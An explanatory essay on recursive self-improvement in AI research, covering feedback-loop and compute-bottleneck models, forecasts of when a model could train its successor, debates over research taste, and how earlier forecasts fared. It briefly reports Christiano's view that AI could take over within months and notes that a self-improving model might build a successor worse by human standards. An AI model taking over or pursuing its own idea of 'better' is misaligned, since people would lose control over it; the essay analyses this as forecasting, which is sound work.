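Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation for current AI and concluded that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger. METR's finding of a doubled pace is compatible with this. For example, if a new model suddenly lets a company do four times as much research work and *b* is 0.5, the pace doubles. But if nothing else grows and *d* is 0.8, the pace falls to 1.15 times the original by the time capability has doubled, and below the original after another doubling.

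Companies keep hiring people and buying chips, which can sustain progress even when the self-improvement loop is too weak to do so alone. This makes the loop's strength hard to measure from outside, and part of what looks like self-improvement may depend on investors continuing to pay for staff and hardware.

Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must already be helping. Capabilities improve through better software and more training compute. If each used to provide half of the progress, and only software has sped up, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software research needs labour and experiments. If these count equally, three times the pace takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra estimates that it took 4 to 9 times the labour at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps takes 10 times by now, because the easier ideas are gone.

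By the bottleneck formula, researchers can't become ten times as fast while a tenth of their original work still depends on them, unless they also change how they work. So either the human share at Anthropic is already very small, or the way of working has changed, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Cotra points out that the tenfold figure is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but those polls are weak evidence. In Kwa's similar calculation in July, doubling the pace of research took only about 3.5 times the labour, so the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

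The loop might also improve the wrong capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on benchmarks of AI research, from broad ones that are useful throughout the economy. A system could keep getting better at those benchmarks without learning what the sports club needs from its membership program. There is some sign of such a gap in daily work. Naam found that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's time horizons would predict.

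### When the chips run short

Agents can copy themselves quickly, but a chip factory takes years to build. How much this matters depends on whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour and computing are equally important and computing stays fixed, research output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

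where *L* is now the amount of labour relative to the start. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L*.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

When σ is below 1, labour is a poor substitute for computing, so extra labour soon becomes useless without more chips. Output in the first column can never more than double, because it follows the bottleneck formula with a human share of 50%, except that chips are now the bottleneck. When σ is above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for missing chips, for example by learning more from small experiments.

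Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that labour could replace computing in one version of the model, but not in a second version that accounts for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading models do. Which result is right depends mainly on whether a discovery about a small model usually holds for a large one. It didn't in the weak-to-strong project, where a method that agents had developed on small models brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

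The data also end before agents did much research, and Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. If computing has a 45% weight in research, that growth alone multiplies total research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, every year. A shortage of computing power would therefore matter most if AI labour grew much faster than computing power, or if the growth in chips slowed.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the idea that computing power is about to halt the acceleration, at least at Anthropic. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders don't know how close any of them is.

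## When do forecasters expect AI to improve itself without people?

In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of about 60% that a leading model will be able to train its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30% by the end of 2027. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described a system that someone could tell to "Make a better version of yourself" and that would do so on its own.

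People could disagree about whether Clark's forecast has come true, because its wording varies. In one place, Clark requires only a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly" build a successor. Axios reported the forecast as a model "fully training its successor", which would happen only if someone allowed it.

### Different events, different dates

Many forecasters moved their predictions to earlier dates in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz took the report to mean that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. He also quoted the writer Benjamin Todd, who had extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads.

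Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also published new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had given a lower estimate in April in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Estimate |
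|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | AI can do all AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | A leading model can train its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd | November 2026 | Nearly all of that research is automatic | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
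| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Full RSI | Perhaps within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

These events differ more than their dates suggest. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its model research and development. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), "led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Claude could therefore lead nearly all of Anthropic's research while people still wrote every prompt.

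The first event that Lifland and colleagues describe could also happen while people still contribute to the research. A company might prefer having only AI researchers to having only human ones, but still do best with both. Clark's event is closer to full recursive self-improvement because nobody helps the model.

Cotra thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. An AI that does all AI research might come before superintelligence or a takeover, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to either.

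In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did, but he has changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating. METR's finding counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. It doesn't rule out a cap on progress at several times today's pace due to a shortage of chips, and Davidson considers such a cap very plausible. He is less confident than Lifland and colleagues that there will be an intelligence explosion.

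The forecasts aren't independent either. Lifland and colleagues call METR's heavily redacted report the biggest influence on their new dates. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Lifland and Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo for help with her article. Agreement among several forecasters may therefore be little more evidence than the forecasts of one or two, as with AI judges that make similar errors.

### From a trend to a date

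In one of their simplest methods, Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in labour uplift (the factor by which AI multiplies the work researchers get done) and got a date of mid-2028 for their AI researcher. A rougher version, based on two polls of Anthropic's staff, illustrates the method.

In March 2026, the median estimate was that AI let employees produce 4 times as much. In October, employees said that it made them about 12 times faster. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but suppose that they measure the same thing. An uplift of 1 means no help from AI, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1, which rose from 3 to 11 in seven months. If it keeps growing exponentially, the uplift *t* months after October is

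$$u(t) = 1 + 11 \times 2^{t/D}, \qquad D = \frac{7}{\log_2(11/3)} \approx 3.7,$$

where *D* is the doubling time in months. The forecaster then has to choose an uplift that counts as full automation.

| Uplift that counts as full automation | Date |
|---|---|
| 25 | February 2027 |
| 100 | October 2027 |
| 1,000 | October 2028 |

The date depends heavily on this choice, and there is no measurement to base it on. The date also depends on how accurate the polls are. Exaggeration that grows from one poll to the next distorts the forecast much more than exaggeration that stays about the same. If the true uplifts were only 2 in March and 5 in October, uplift would still reach 100 by February 2028. But if staff exaggerated more in October than in March, and the true figures were 4 and 6, it wouldn't reach 100 until March 2030.

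A bigger assumption is that AI will take over choosing goals as readily as it took over coding. The polls measured how much AI helps people with their present work. If people keep doing 5% of the original work and the mix of work stays the same, the uplift can never exceed 20, so the curve would flatten before it reached even the lowest threshold in the table. A forecaster who uses the polls to predict full automation has to assume that people's share of the work will shrink almost to nothing.

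The other methods have versions of the same problem. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much work Claude leads gives a date of late 2027, but the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over. Extending the recent growth in research taste directly gives July or September 2027.

Lifland and colleagues get the earliest median date, February 2027, from the group's full model when they keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, as METR's figures imply. In the median simulation, AI already had the research taste of a typical researcher by September. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts when there was a score to follow, so this is believable if that is what taste means. It's much less believable if taste means judging which projects are worthwhile, because the best model was still well behind experienced researchers at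 that.

### Is research taste just another skill?

Clark argues that AI may be able to improve itself without inventing radically new ideas, which he doesn't think it can do yet. Researchers occasionally have an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the time they enlarge a system that already works, see what breaks and fix it, or run an old experiment with different settings. Clark expects AI to be able to do this work itself, though it would improve more slowly than if it also had new ideas.

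He supports this with benchmarks on which models have improved quickly. In one, agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Models were further behind on PostTrainBench, where they train small models to do better on various tests. By April 2026, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while researchers at leading companies had trained versions of the same small models that scored 51%.

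All of these tests have a score, so they support the claim about trial and error better than the claim that models are acquiring taste. Whether trial and error can replace taste depends on the resources each trial takes. If one in 50 of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 1,000 of an agent's, the agent needs on average 20 times as many trials for each success.

| Cost of one test | Researcher's cost per success | Agent's cost per success |
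|---|---|---|
| $500 | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| $1 million | $50 million | $1 billion |

A large AI company could afford the agent's trial and error at $500 a test, especially if the agent worked around the clock, but if each test cost $1 million, even slightly better research taste would save a lot of money. Trial and error is therefore a good substitute for taste if cheap experiments on small models show what will work on large ones. They didn't in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, and Davidson says many useful algorithms may appear only at larger scales.

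Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, accepts that a company could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a machine learning conference, he says this might only mean that a model suggests many small changes to its design or training data, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are settings that researchers adjust when they train a model) and doubts that success at it would amount to much. In his view, replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers around the world would be a far greater achievement.

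Narayanan thinks AI will improve quickly where a computer can check the result, as it can with a model's speed. Nobody has a clear test of creativity, so it's hard to train a model to be more creative. Salvaggio similarly attributes recent progress in coding and mathematics largely to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

The best evidence for this side is a study from summer 2026 that Salvaggio describes. Agents received the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering, but didn't respond well to feedback and kept going when an approach was obviously failing. They failed even though people had already chosen the questions, which seriously weakens the case that agents will soon choose good questions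 themselves.

Newer models may do better on the same test. A training signal can also be useful even if it is expensive to collect. AI companies eventually find out whether a research project produced a better model, and they could use records of past projects to train models to predict which new ones will succeed. Those records would be incomplete, because they don't show how rejected projects would have turned out. Even so, AI research has an advantage over the sports club, which has no such record of what its members want.

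Another objection is that some goals depend on what people want. Narayanan expects that deciding which properties an AI system should have will be hard to automate, and that researchers will spend more of their time on evaluation. This is a good reason for people to stay involved, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent full RSI. A model told to make a better version of itself could use its own definition of "better" and build a successor that is worse by our standards.

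Creativity might also require something that larger models and more training can't supply. Narayanan hypothesizes that people improve their understanding of a problem while they work on it, so they can sleep on it and solve it more easily the next day, and that current models can't do this. If no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the current technology has a fundamental flaw and that people will have to invent the way forward.

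Clark wrote in May that AI hadn't yet shown much creativity, but that its results in mathematics were suggestive. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September makes it much harder to argue that models can't find important new ideas. It is weaker evidence that they can choose goals, because people had picked the problem and a computer could check the proof. On present evidence, Clark's case is strong for research where tests are reliable and easy to run, but the sceptics have a stronger case when it comes to deciding what to test.

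### How earlier forecasts turned out

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast should be compared with AI's own contribution to the faster pace, which is about 1.7 times by METR's figures. The 12-fold speedup in the staff poll isn't comparable because it concerns people's work.

Greenblatt's forecast was therefore probably too low, but METR's estimate is too uncertain to prove it. If the pace were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be 1.24, within Greenblatt's range. With the lower estimate of 1.4, based on models from all developers, the contribution would be 1.32, just above Greenblatt's range.

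The AI Futures Project had also expected slower acceleration. In August, its model put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November at less than 4%, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, the model's most bullish author. The group now calculates that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Some older forecasts are easier to check. Several appear in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Greenblatt wrote in November 2025. Clark's essay also mentions Cotra's forecast.

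| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Too early |
| METR's trend as of November 2025: agents complete half of 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026 | Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week | Too cautious |
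| Cotra: tasks of about 100 hours are a reasonable expectation for the end of 2026 | The same | Probably too early |
| Greenblatt: AI perhaps doubles the speed of research engineering by early 2027 | Kwa's best guess for all research work was already 2.5 times in July 2026 | Probably too cautious |

The article mainly discussed a forecast Anthropic made in March 2025. The company expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Greenblatt took this to include doing virtually all AI research without people. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, and proposed to count it as wrong if AI clearly lacked these abilities by the start of July 2027.

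He also worked out what would have to happen first, to make the forecast easier to check early. By September 2026, AI would speed up research engineers about fivefold and complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months. In October or November, it would usually be able to complete huge software projects whose results are easy to check. By December, it would do virtually all research engineering.

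AI is on or ahead of this schedule in some respects. Redwood Research reported by April that AI could often complete huge projects with easily checked results, and Anthropic's staff reported more than a fivefold speedup in October. But in OpenAI's figures from November, agents working without help finished only 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Those figures come from a different company and different tasks, but they are far from full automation of research engineering. The forecast seems to have been wrong mainly about how well agents would work alone.

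Forecasters have also changed their minds repeatedly. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, partly because the group expected less help from AI along the way. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

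Greenblatt also revised his forecast in both directions. After GPT-5 was released in August 2025, he roughly halved his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated within three years, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). By April 2026 he had almost doubled his estimate for the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. It's reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but dates that moved by years in 2026 could easily move by years again in 2027.

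### What would justify earlier or later dates

Several observations over the next year or two would help to settle which forecasts are right.

| What to watch | Reason to expect an earlier date | Reason to expect a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | It rises from 26% to well over half by mid-2027, and people write fewer of the prompts | It stops rising once the remaining work is mostly choosing problems |
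| Pace of progress | It keeps rising at several companies | It falls back after a single jump |
| Small models trained entirely by agents | They match researchers' versions on held-out tests | Agents still achieve about half of what researchers do |
| Research questions without a score | Agents abandon failing approaches and propose questions that experts want answered | Agents improve only on tasks with a visible score |
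| Discoveries on small models | Most of them also work on leading models | Most of them need expensive retesting |

The forecast in the third row should provide evidence soonest. In May, Clark expected to see a model train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. He expected this to happen first with models much smaller than the leading ones, because they cost far less to train. If agents can't do this even for a small model by mid-2028, his forecast for the end of that year will look much too optimistic. A success would be convincing only if people hadn't supplied the training method or the ideas, and if the successor could then build a better model.

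A forecast date could also pass unmet because people deliberately slowed AI development. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody will do this, although the group wants a pause. If companies or governments agreed to one, 2027 could pass without an AI that does all AI research, and nobody would know whether the forecasts had been right about the technology.
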